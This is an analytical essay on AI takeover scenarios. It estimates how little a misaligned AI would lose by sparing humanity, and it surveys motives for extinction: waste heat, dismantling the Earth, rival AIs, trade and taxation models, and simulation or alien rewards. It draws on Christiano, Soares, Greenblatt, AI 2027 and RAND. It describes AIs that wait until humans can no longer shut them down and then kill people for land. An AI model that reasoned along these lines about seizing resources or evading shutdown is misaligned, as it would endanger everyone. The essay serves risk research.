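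The gap would also have to move. Objects closer to the Sun orbit faster, so a fixed hole in the swarm would soon drift out of line with the Earth. At 0.4 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, about as far out as Mercury, a collector completes an orbit in 92 days. For people on Earth to see the whole Sun, the opening at that distance would have to be about 840,000 km wide. A collector passing through the middle would cross the opening in about seven hours, roughly once every four months, and would have to turn edge-on each time to let the light past. Putting all the collectors above or below the Earth's orbit wouldn't work, because anything orbiting the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice per orbit.

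At any moment, about one collector in 80,000 would be in the opening. That is a tiny part of the swarm, but about 27,000 times the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. The opening has to be this large because the Sun is far wider than the Earth, and most of the light passing through would miss the Earth. Collectors further out could catch some of it. If Anyone Builds It accepts that an AI with a swarm could probably preserve the Earth, but says that this would require effort, and the geometry supports both claims.

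### Taking the planet apart

A swarm needs material, and If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI could also turn the Earth's matter into probes to send to other stars. Greenblatt likewise mentions taking the planet apart. Pulling all the Earth's matter apart against its own gravity would require about 2.5 × 10^32 joules. Collecting that much energy would take about 45 million years with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about a week with the Sun's entire output.

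An AI could therefore dismantle the Earth quickly only after it had built a swarm, and it would probably get the material somewhere else. Removing a kilogram from Mercury takes, on average, about an eighth as much energy as removing one from the Earth, because Mercury's gravity is weaker. Mercury's matter, spread over a sphere at the planet's distance from the Sun, would provide about 7 kg for every square metre. Binder's panels weigh about 100 grams per square metre, so Mercury could supply enough material for many swarms, even if much of its rock were useless.

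The Earth would be a poor first source of matter, but an AI that always wanted more would get to it eventually. Everyone would be dead before it finished dismantling the planet. If just 1% of the energy used to do so heated the Earth, that would be nearly 700 times the amount needed to boil the oceans.

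## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity

An AI that left the Earth alone would still have plenty of other matter and energy to use, so critics of the argument for extinction ask how much it would lose by leaving people alive. Christiano, replying to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Greenblatt takes a similar view in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could ever have through that delay.

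### What a month is worth

In both estimates, an AI that spared humanity would mainly lose time. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress this delay. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, they write that an AI that refused to use up the Earth would lose time while galaxies moved out of its reach.

Galaxies slip out of reach because the universe is expanding faster and faster. Beyond a certain distance, nothing that leaves the Earth today can ever arrive, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and counts about 20 billion galaxies within it. The distance shrinks by about one light year every year. Since the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the share lost each year is about

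3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000

Ord estimates that roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, or three galaxies, moves out of reach each year. A month's delay would therefore lose an AI about one part in 60 billion. At that rate, losing a billionth of the reachable galaxies corresponds to a delay of five years, and losing a trillionth to just under two days. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year", which is well within his range.

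Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that the proportion lost to delay is nearly the same at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. This result assumes the standard theory of cosmology. If the expansion of the universe turned out not to be accelerating, galaxies would not move out of reach in this way, and an AI would probably lose even less by waiting.

Stars also burn fuel that an AI might prefer to save. The Sun fuses about one part in 75 billion of its hydrogen each year. If that rate is typical, and the AI could take stars apart to stop them burning, the lost fuel would add less than a tenth to what the AI would lose by a delay.

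Ord concluded that humanity needn't hurry into space. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or improved the odds of success by as much. An AI would face the same choice. If it decided to spend a few years perfecting its first probes, it could keep people alive during those years without delaying the launch.

### Where the delay comes from

Christiano and Greenblatt give the length of the delay as a guess. A simple model shows what the guess requires. Suppose an AI starts with industry the size of today's, which doubles every year, roughly the rate in Binder's central estimate. It sets aside a share s of that industry to keep people alive and never takes it back. The rest then needs a little longer to reach any given size, and the delay, measured in doubling times, is

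log₂(1 / (1 − s))

Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, which is 4% of the energy people use today. If industry doubled every year, setting aside 4% of it would delay the AI by three weeks. People also need water, medicine and somewhere to live, and growing food takes far more energy than the food contains. But even leaving people half of all present industry would delay the AI by only a year, which would put one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies beyond its reach.

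The faster an AI's industry grows, the less sparing people would delay it. If industry doubled every ten days, setting aside 4% of it would delay the AI by 14 hours, and setting aside half would delay it by ten days. Christiano said the delay would be hours or days under the very rapid progress that people at MIRI tend to expect, though he finds such progress implausible. So the people most convinced that an AI would kill everyone also tend to expect the kind of growth that would give it the least to gain by doing so.

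Keeping the Earth habitable would take longer, because the AI would have to limit the heat from its industry there. At 64 times today's energy use, waste heat would warm the planet by about 2 °C, and four more doublings would make much of it unlivable. An AI that wanted to protect the planet could stop near the first level and carry out the next four doublings in space. If each took two years there instead of one, the AI would lose four years, or about one part in 1.25 billion. The two-year figure is invented. If the AI already had factories on the Moon by then, it might lose no time, but if moving industry off the planet turned out to be very hard, it could lose decades.

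### Sunlight and body heat

To spare humanity, an AI that had spread beyond the Earth would have to keep going without whatever people used. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares the sunlight that falls on the Earth, one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune.

That comparison counts only the Sun, but the AI could also use other stars. Ord puts the power of all the starlight in the reachable universe at about 4 × 10^46 watts. The sunlight that falls on the Earth is about one part in 2 × 10^29 of that. Even if leaving a gap for the Earth wasted thousands of times more light than the planet receives, the AI would lose far less than it would from a month's delay.

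Human bodies need still less. The 800 gigawatts they run on is about one part in 475 trillion of the Sun's output. Crops use light inefficiently, so growing enough to feed everyone would take roughly 2,000 times as much power, but that is still only one part in 200 billion of the Sun's output. Over the long run, then, the energy people used would make little difference to an AI. Sparing them would hold it back almost entirely in the first few years, when its industry was small and still on Earth.

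### Earth, shelters or uploads

An AI could keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Greenblatt ranks three options by how much of the AI's resources they would use. Preserving the Earth would use the most, though he thinks it would probably be less than a billionth. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecked the planet would use less. Keeping them only as uploads, meaning copies of their minds that run on computers, would use the least, which he thinks might be around a trillionth. Nobody knows how to make an upload, but an AI that had taken over the world might work it out.

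The following table turns these options into delays. The first two rows use the model above, and the third works backwards from Greenblatt's trillionth.

| What the AI keeps | Assumed delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | 4 years | 1 in 1.25 billion |
| People in shelters, using 6% of present industry | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| People as uploads | 2 days | 1 in 900 billion |

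The differences between the rows matter more to people than to the AI. An AI that cared slightly about people and not at all about forests or oceans would have no reason to choose the first row if the second also kept people alive. It would protect the Earth only if it valued people having a planet, beyond their survival, more than what it would give up to protect it. If it saw no difference between a person and an upload, it would choose the third row and upload people, which many would regard as being killed. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would not have accepted it after thinking it over.

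*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will probably survive without power. A comment under the essay describes an option that would take even fewer resources. An AI unwilling to spare much could skip the uploads, keep some genetic data and an archive of the internet, and restart humanity later, when convenient. Everyone now living would die, as the comment acknowledges. A person's genome takes up about four megabytes if stored only as differences from a standard one, so everybody's would fit on roughly a thousand large hard disks.

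### Forty-one stones

Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI would still need a reason to spare humanity, even if doing so took very few of its resources. They do not argue that it would take many. It would take you almost no effort to keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Most people could easily spare enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill permanently well fed, and they don't do that either.

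In *The Sun is big*|

Yudkowsky adds that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants it and very little on his fortune. Even if he spent $77 at a time on random things until he went broke, he would buy fewer than three billion of them. There are far more possible things to buy, so he would almost certainly miss any particular one.

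This is a good answer to the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, that an AI would leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is large. It is a weaker answer to Christiano, because humanity would have built the AI and would already be there when it took over, which distinguishes it from the endless other things the AI could spend resources on. Rich people do pay for odd things that mean something to them. A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* who liked the Arnault comparison also recalled that Jeff Bezos had raised Apollo rocket engines from the sea floor and donated them for exhibition. But the commenter worried that the rest of us don't get to choose what a billionaire finds meaningful.

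Yudkowsky and Soares also write that an AI would spare the 800 gigawatts only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with that power. The AI would have the rest of the Sun's output for the things it valued most, so human survival would compete only with the best remaining use of the last 475-trillionth. If each extra watt was worth less to the AI than the one before, that use might be worth very little, and even a weak preference for sparing humanity could be enough.

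### Two AIs that differ by a billionth

Two simple goals show where the sides disagree. Let R be the share of reachable resources that an AI ends up with, where 1 means all of them. The first AI's score is just

R

The second AI's score is

R + w × S

where S is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't, and w is the weight it gives to their survival. Suppose that sparing people takes a month and so costs one part in 60 billion, and that people pose no threat and have no use.

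The first AI scores 1 if it kills everyone and very slightly less than 1 if it doesn't, so it kills everyone. It would do the same if the difference were a trillion times smaller. If the second AI's w is one billionth, it loses one part in 60 billion by sparing people and gains 60 times as much from their survival, so it spares them. It would be undecided if w were exactly one part in 60 billion, and below that it would kill them or look for a way to keep them alive with fewer resources.

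Soares and Christiano can both be right about the AI each has in mind. Soares wrote only about an AI that doesn't care at all whether humans survive. Christiano thought it more important to settle whether a real AI would be like that, since an AI would give up so little by sparing humanity that even a tiny preference for human survival would be enough reason to do it. He added that the preference could also be against human survival.

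### How much a trillionth is

Christiano converted the weight an AI would need to give human survival into dollars, which made it sound trivial. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in.

The loss sounds much less trivial when counted in stars. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, so a trillionth of them is at least a billion, and a month's delay loses at least 17 billion. On these figures, an AI willing to give up at most a million stars for humanity would kill everyone to avoid the delay, even though giving up that many might seem extraordinarily generous.

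A commenter under Greenblatt's notes gave an example that has this problem, in which an AI loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. If it killed everyone, it would lose 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars. The commenter thought such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive. But Ord calculates that each second of delay loses thousands of stars, so the AI would wait a couple of hours at most. Even with industry that doubled every ten days, the model above gives a delay of 14 hours.

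Whether slight care is enough therefore depends on how that care grows with the AI's resources. If the AI's values work like a budget with a fixed share for people, the amount set aside for them grows as the AI gains resources, and Christiano's comparison holds. The same is true if the AI values each extra star less than the last. But if it adds up stars and lives at a fixed rate, the stars will far outweigh the lives. Human values look more like a budget, since rich countries spend more on wildlife than poor ones do, but no one has ever had resources on the scale of a billion stars.

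### Living people or something like them

As with wolves and dogs, an AI's slight care might end up attached to a substitute for people. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expects it to build an optimized facsimile, which he counts as killing us. He compares this to humans who decide to preserve the environment but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. They might leave little wild nature by the time they finished.

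Christiano replied that people care a little about what actual cows want, as well as about having cow-shaped things around. He argued that if someone tried to help a weaker creature and it clearly hated the help, most people would try something else. Soares answered that an AI could respect people's wishes in many different ways, most of which would go badly. For example, it might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people would survive. But he accepted that if an AI devoted even a trillionth of its resources to people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today could well have an enjoyable future.

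Christiano's argument is stronger on whether people would be killed. An AI doesn't need a subtle theory of human wants to learn that people would rather not be killed, because they would tell it. Soares's worry is more convincing about what kind of life they would have if the AI spared them.

Another commenter under his post suggested a motive that would avoid the problem of substitutes. An AI that had learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings, as a person might avoid treading on a stranger's garden without caring for flowers. It would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone. Facsimiles could not replace them, because the AI would be respecting the particular people who already existed.

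### Whether training would leave any care at all

Christiano argues that minds are messy and their preferences seem to form haphazardly, so there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that made it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't. He has also pointed out that humans, our only example of a highly intelligent species, would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. This is easy to believe, since a millionth of the world's output is about $100 million a year and a single large conservation charity can spend more than that.

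*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training might give an AI some concern for humanity. Language models learn from human writing, and developers try, with some success, to make them value people. An AI trained this way might care about humanity roughly as much as people would care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would not let the octopuses die out if we could save them safely and with very few resources.

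Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, if the care has to last once the AI is far more capable and has reflected on its values. A commenter under his post described one way the care could fail to last. While the AI is weak, satisfying a value such as "people seem happy" might involve keeping people alive, but a much stronger AI could find a way to satisfy it without them.

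The commenter under Greenblatt's notes objected instead that an AI that cared about people for their own sake wouldn't have taken over, so a takeover is evidence that developers failed to make it care. This objection applies to strong care but not to slight care, because an AI that valued human survival at a billionth of the universe would have had very little reason to hold back from a takeover and would still have a reason to spare people afterward.

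Yudkowsky's own account of AI goals makes it harder to believe that an AI would give people a weight of exactly zero. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he considers why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping when it had enough. He suggests that training might give it a hundred different wants, and that at least one of them would probably be open-ended, so that a little more energy would always help. But a hundred wants formed by training on human writing are also likely to include one that concerns people. He could fairly reply that many kinds of wants are open-ended, whereas a wish to keep living people alive is quite specific.

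Others point out that humans have wiped out many species and treated indigenous peoples terribly, and one commenter under the essay about disempowerment asked why an AI trained on human data would behave any better. But much of that harm happened because people wanted land or labour that was very valuable to them. The essay notes that the species now in danger are mostly those that are expensive to preserve. Human history shows that people who care slightly about others will often harm them for a large gain, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the gain is one part in 60 billion.

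Experiments can't yet settle the matter, because nobody can distinguish an AI that gives people a weight of one billionth in its decisions from one that gives them no weight.

### Impatience

The estimates above assume a patient AI, which loses by a month's delay only because some distant galaxies slip out of reach. An impatient AI would lose much more. Greenblatt says that slight care for humans could fail to save them if a month's delay lost the AI much more than one part in a million of what it values. Even mild impatience could cause a loss that large. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about one part in 1,200 by waiting a month. If it wanted as much industry as possible by a fixed date, and its industry doubled every year, it would lose almost 6%.

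An impatient AI would be more worrying in power than a patient one, but Greenblatt adds that it is less likely to take over. It would care less about a prize that took years to win, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

An AI might also want the Earth in particular. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn this planet into a giant data centre. Other planets would then be no substitute, and people could survive only if the AI was willing to move them or leave them some room.

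### AIs at war with each other

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. A few days' delay barely changes how much AIs as a whole can eventually have, but it can greatly change each one's share. An AI at war might strip the Earth to build weapons faster, even if it would gladly have spared people in peacetime.

Suppose two equally strong AIs double their industry every year, and one of them gives up a month to shelter humanity. From then on it is 94% as large as its rival, with 48.6% of their combined industry instead of 50%. If they later divide the galaxies in proportion, it loses 1.4% of the total because of that month, over 800 million times what an AI with no rival would have lost. Protecting the Earth would set it back four years, or four doublings, leaving it a sixteenth of its rival's size. If the two went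 to war and the larger AI won, the smaller one could lose everything.

A weight of one billionth on human survival would be too small to protect people in such a race. Each AI would have to value human survival at more than a hundredth of all it hoped to gain before it would build even shelters. A single caring AI would also find it hard to prevent the danger, since its rival's waste heat could kill people as easily as its own.

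The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to protect people together. If both gave up the same month, neither would fall behind, and each would again lose one part in 60 billion. Each would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement, which might be easier for machines that could inspect each other's factories and software. Greenblatt therefore lists racing as a problem only where AIs cannot coordinate and where one of them would lose a substantial share of resources by sparing people.

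If Soares is right that one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage, this danger would be brief, though a war of a few months could still kill most people. Peace between AIs would not guarantee humanity's safety either. Another commenter under Soares's post observed that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

### Never getting round to it

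An AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die, even if it had no rivals and was in no hurry, because it never acted on such a small concern. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny aims that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. For example, no government runs a $100-a-year programme, because approving it would cost more than that.

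He considers this failure plausible but unlikely in an AI. A trillionth of an AI's eventual resources would be more than enough to run a great many copies of itself to look after people. The risk is greater at the start, when the AI has few machines and is still finishing its takeover. People soon die without food or breathable air, so the AI would have to act on its slight concern while some of them were still alive.

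## Reasons an AI might have to keep people alive

An AI that cared slightly about people would spare them for their own sake. An AI that didn't care at all might still spare them because it had a use for them (U in the decision rule). It might need their labour, gain from trading with them, or get more by taxing them than by robbing them. It might also expect someone else to reward it for leaving them alive.

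### Who would run the power stations

Every AI today depends on human workers, who mine the copper, repair the power lines, make the chips and replace the ones that fail. An AI that killed everyone now would stop running soon, when the electricity failed. This reason to keep people alive is strongest while an AI is weak, when it has the most to fear from people but the fewest machines to replace them with.

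An AI that keeps people alive for their labor loses that reason once machines can do the work. AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes how that might happen. In its "race" ending, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 could perhaps seize power openly in late 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. In 2028 it still needs human workers, so people who have lost their jobs to AI build its factories, following instructions it sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the factories produce a million robots a month. By late 2029, only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy, and most people live on a generous basic income.

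A successor to the American and Chinese AIs kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, several months after it has stopped needing them. By then its factories have filled the industrial zones and much of the ocean. It builds around people for about three months, then finds them too much in the way. In the decision rule, U has already fallen almost to zero, but the AI kills people only when it wants their land, which raises G.

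Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives the same condition, saying that a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The date is much less certain than the order of events. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, though they knew that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for a rapid acceleration in AI research had moved from 2027 to 2028.

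An AI could stop needing people long before it had a robot for every worker. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, and building that many robots at a million a month would take 300 years. But the AI wouldn't have to replace workers such as hairdressers, whose jobs only serve other people. Suppose the mines, factories and power stations it relies on employ 100 million people, an invented figure, and a robot that never sleeps does the work of four of them. The AI would then need 25 million robots, which would take about fifteen months to build if production started at a million a month and doubled every year.

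Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar handover in their book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect AIs to begin by paying or blackmailing people to act for them, and later to control machinery and robots directly. People would stop being necessary at some point between those two stages. The book also uses a fictional extinction story to suggest that even an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity. One advantage Yudkowsky and Soares give this AI is that it can copy itself almost instantly, while a human adult takes about 20 years to produce. Copies could take over office work at once, so people would remain necessary longest in manual jobs.

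### A better trading partner

People might still have useful work to offer after robots had taken over the factories. Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain better than AIs at some valuable tasks. Even if AIs became better at everything, comparative advantage might make it worth leaving some work to people.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers this kind of argument by comparing people to cows. He argues that one big reason people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts is that nobody can yet reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow meat, the number of cows might collapse. Likewise, he argues, an AI would trade with people only until it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that worked without payment.

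Trade may not give an AI enough reason to keep people alive, because people need food, land and energy every year, and the AI could use those for something else. Comparative advantage doesn't remove this problem, since the AI might gain more from using those resources itself than from trading with the people they support. The atoms in people's bodies are a weaker reason to kill them. Atoms are plentiful, so an AI that wanted to build a drone could use other material and go on trading with people.

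Suppose a robot can do 100 units of research in a day or smelt 100 kg of zinc, while a person can do 1 unit of research or smelt 10 kg of zinc. The robot is better at both, but it gives up a unit of research for each kilogram of zinc, while the person gives up only a tenth of a unit. If the AI gives the person half a unit of research per kilogram, it gives up half as much research as it would by having the robot smelt the zinc. The person gets 5 units of research for a day of smelting, instead of the 1 unit they could have done themselves, so both gain.

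However, the person's 10 kg saves the AI only a tenth of a robot's day. If a robot and its computer run on 1,000 watts, a tenth of that is 100 watts, which a human body uses just to stay alive. Growing the person's food takes far more power. One person's share of the world's farmland, covered with solar panels, could run 220 such robots. Even if the person worked for nothing, an AI that was free to take the land would gain far more from it than from the person's work.

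People's labour could become worth less to an AI than the food needed to keep them alive, just as horses' work became worth less than their hay. If people owned farmland and could defend their claim to it, the AI would have to pay them rent, which would probably be worth far more than their labour. But after a takeover, people would own only what the AI let them keep, so they couldn't rely on that income.

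An AI might also want to learn from people. One commenter on Soares's post listed both science and trade as reasons to keep some people. But an AI could study a small number of people, or records of them. In AI 2027, robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for study or possible revival.

### An AI that taxes people

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he considers an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI can buy it or steal it. He then removes people's protections one at a time and works out what the AI would do.

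At first, people are strong enough to punish theft. The AI prefers stealing to buying, but it prefers buying to being punished for stealing. So it buys the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. They will do so if they would lose more by putting up with the theft than by punishing it. Otherwise they let it go, and the AI steals.

Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength. People can now flee to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything gets a large amount once, but much less in later years, because people leave and take their ability to produce zinc with them. It could instead skim, meaning that it takes little enough for them to stay. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets in each year after that, and T what it gets each year by skimming. The letter δ stands for how much the AI values next year's zinc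 compared with this year's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI skims if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

The left-hand side reflects what the AI would lose later by taking everything, and the right-hand side is what it gives up this year by holding back. With invented values of 10 for S, 6 for T and 2 for s, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. If it valued next year's zinc less than half as much as this year's, it would take everything and let people die.

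Thompson then considers an AI without rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. The same formula applies, now because people who lose everything they make have little reason to make more, so an AI that robs them shrinks its own future income. A patient AI instead taxes them and leaves enough for them to keep working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in how much it produces. Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient, because it could back itself up and live indefinitely. He warns that trying to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future could backfire, since an impatient AI would rob people.

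In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no long-term stake in human output. Thompson answers that people could produce just enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to pay in advance for more. It would do this if the zinc, discounted for the wait, was still worth more to it than leaving people alone, and otherwise it would ignore them. Thompson adapted this argument from the economist Peter Leeson's work on how people traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

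Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. If he is right, a powerful AI with no concern for people would not always take everything at once. Life under it could still be grim, because Thompson says his reasoning also covers an AI that enslaved people and gave them food, health care and education if doing so raised their output.

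But in every version of the model, the AI wants something that people produce. It can buy from people, steal from them, tax them or leave them alone. It can't take over the mines and the land and run them with robots, though that option matters most to whether people survive. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to explain why the AI would want human output at all, so his model has the same difficulty with upkeep.

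Adding that choice changes the result. Suppose replacing people earns the AI nothing in the first year, while it builds the machines, and 9 units every year after that. The other numbers stay the same. The table shows the total value of each plan, with later years discounted.

| Value of next year compared with this year (δ) | Steal everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | 10 | 6 |
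| 0.6 | 13 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 81 |

The impatient AI steals and the moderately patient one taxes, as in Thompson's model. But the most patient AI replaces people, because it is willing to give up a year's income to earn more in later years. With these numbers, replacing people is the best plan whenever δ is above two-thirds. If machines could earn the AI only 5 units a year, taxing people would be better for it than replacing them, however patient it was. So patience protects people only as long as they produce more for the AI than machines would with the same resources.

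Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't need anything from people. He says it would have little reason to rob them, but its industry might still harm them, in which case they could bribe it to do less damage. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. This is true, but they couldn't bribe the AI if they had nothing it wanted.

### Giving AIs legal rights

Salib and Goldstein want people and AIs to begin trading before any AI is strong enough to take over. Under present law, the company that made an AI owns it and can switch it off or retrain it at will, and the police and courts would support the company. A misaligned AI would already expect to lose everything once its owners noticed its goals, so threatening it with further punishment would hardly deter it.

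Salib and Goldstein don't think a legal right not to be shut down would solve this. People couldn't credibly promise to respect such a right as AIs became more capable, and people would lose whatever the AI gained from it. Contracts are different because both sides gain. For example, a person might offer an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. The AI would also need the right to own property, so that it could keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who harmed it. Corporations already have these rights. Once an AI had property, fines could deter it because it would have something to lose.

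A contract to keep the peace between humans and an AI wouldn't work, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. Peace would instead depend on the value of future trade. In Salib and Goldstein's figures, a surprise attack is worth 2,000 more to the AI than peace without trade, so future trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to the AI to deter an attack.

The value of trading with people could run out. Suppose trade is worth 500 a year to an AI that expects to stop needing people in ten years. At the start, the remaining trade is worth 5,000, so the AI prefers peace. After six years only 2,000 remains, and from then on the AI would do better to attack.

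Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, meaning roughly human-level ability with wide margins on either side. They accept that a much stronger AI "may simply not need anything from humans", but argue that comparative advantage could keep people useful for longer than many expect. That would delay the point when trade stopped being worthwhile, perhaps by a long time, but not for an AI that could take people's land without a fight.

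### Aliens, simulations and distant agents

An AI with no use for people might still expect someone else to pay for them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human brain states and sell them to aliens, who might put the revived humans in something like a zoo. A commenter under his post asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want such a zoo, then suggested that there could be many alien civilizations and only some would have to care.

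An AI might keep people alive to trade them to aliens, but only if it expected to meet aliens who wanted humans and had something to offer in return. AI 2027 assumes that the AI would find none within about fifty million light years of our galaxy. Even if the AI expected to find buyers, it could keep records of people to trade and let everyone die.

Christiano suggested two reasons that don't require the AI to meet anyone. One is that it might be in a simulation. If people somewhere kept control of their AIs, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and give resources to the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that really had taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. Sparing people might take only one part in 60 billion of its resources, so a small chance of a reward could be enough reason to spare them. If the AI put the chance of being in a simulation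 at one in a million, and the reward was worth a thousandth of those resources, the expected reward would be 60 times the loss.

His other reason is evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. In a large enough universe, there may be many distant agents that reason much as the AI does. If the AI spares a weak civilization that some of them value, this is evidence that they are doing the same for things it values. The AI can't influence these agents or even find out whether they exist. ECL gives it a reason to spare humanity only if it believes that they exist, that they decide in a similar way, and that its own choice is good evidence of theirs.

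Soares wrote that ECL seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he tried to look at it closely. He found all these possibilities relatively implausible, though he didn't claim to be very confident, and he allowed that humanity might get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. Christiano objected that Soares and Yudkowsky had never given a plausible argument for dismissing such reasons to keep people alive. A commenter who agreed with Soares thought that relying on helpful aliens amounted to giving up, but that objection doesn't bear on how an AI would reason.

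The calculation is unreliable because nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that outsiders would reward an AI for keeping people alive. The AI could also imagine outsiders who would reward it for using the Earth differently. It would spare people for this reason only if it took such guesses seriously and thought the outsiders who wanted people alive were more likely to exist, or more generous, than the rest.

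## How the motives combine and how many people would die

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI's use for energy would be enough reason for it to kill people. He says the danger of a rival AI makes the outcome "overdetermined", meaning that it has several causes and any one of them would have been enough.

### One condition behind every motive

Because the argument relies on several motives, it can survive a mistake about one of them. If harvesting forests turned out to take more energy than it yielded, an indifferent AI might still kill people to prevent a rival from emerging. But the motives all depend on the AI giving too little weight to human survival. If it gave human survival enough weight, none of them would lead it to kill humanity.

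Suppose the threat motive, the resource motive and side effects each have a 50% chance of leading an AI to kill everyone. If these chances were independent, like coin tosses, the total chance of extinction would be 87.5%. But suppose all three depend entirely on whether the AI cares enough about people, and there is a 50% chance that it does. Then the total is only 50%, and a fourth or fifth motive would not raise it. This doesn't undermine Soares's argument as he states it, because an indifferent AI by definition doesn't care about people, but it does mean that a long list of motives adds little to the case that a real AI would kill everyone.

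How much an AI would need to care about humans to spare them depends on its motive for killing them. Caring strongly would weaken every motive, but caring slightly would mainly prevent deaths after the AI has won.

One motive can also give rise to another. People who saw an AI's factories overheating the planet would have nothing to lose by fighting, so an AI that had been content to ignore them would have a reason to kill them. One reader of Greenblatt's notes concluded that people would rarely die merely as a side effect of the AI's industry, since they would either stop the AI early or provoke it into exterminating them. That is plausible while people can still threaten the AI. Once they can't, its industry could kill them without any conflict.

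### Which motives reach the last survivor

An AI that killed people to remove a threat would have less and less reason to continue as the survivors became fewer and weaker. So would an AI that wanted their land, at least until it needed the remotest islands too. But an AI that overheated the planet or blocked the Sun would not have to find anyone, because the heat or darkness would reach every island, and people in shelters would last only as long as their food and equipment did.

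RAND, an American research organisation, published a report in 2025 on how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarised the conclusions in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe them out. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

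The team also concluded that none of the scenarios it studied could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim for extinction, control the key physical systems, get human help without exposing its plan, and be able to carry on without people. An AI that had already taken over would control those systems and would not need to hide its plan. If machines could also run its industry, the only remaining requirement would be that it aimed for extinction.

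The RAND conclusion about intent is convincing for an AI acting in today's world, but it does not extend to one whose industry keeps growing for years after a takeover. It therefore does not contradict the claim that industry could kill everyone as a side effect. The RAND team studied how an AI might exploit threats that already exist. It judged, for example, that speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to the poles. Moving there would not protect them from an industry whose waste heat kept doubling.

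In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objected to the RAND report, arguing that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

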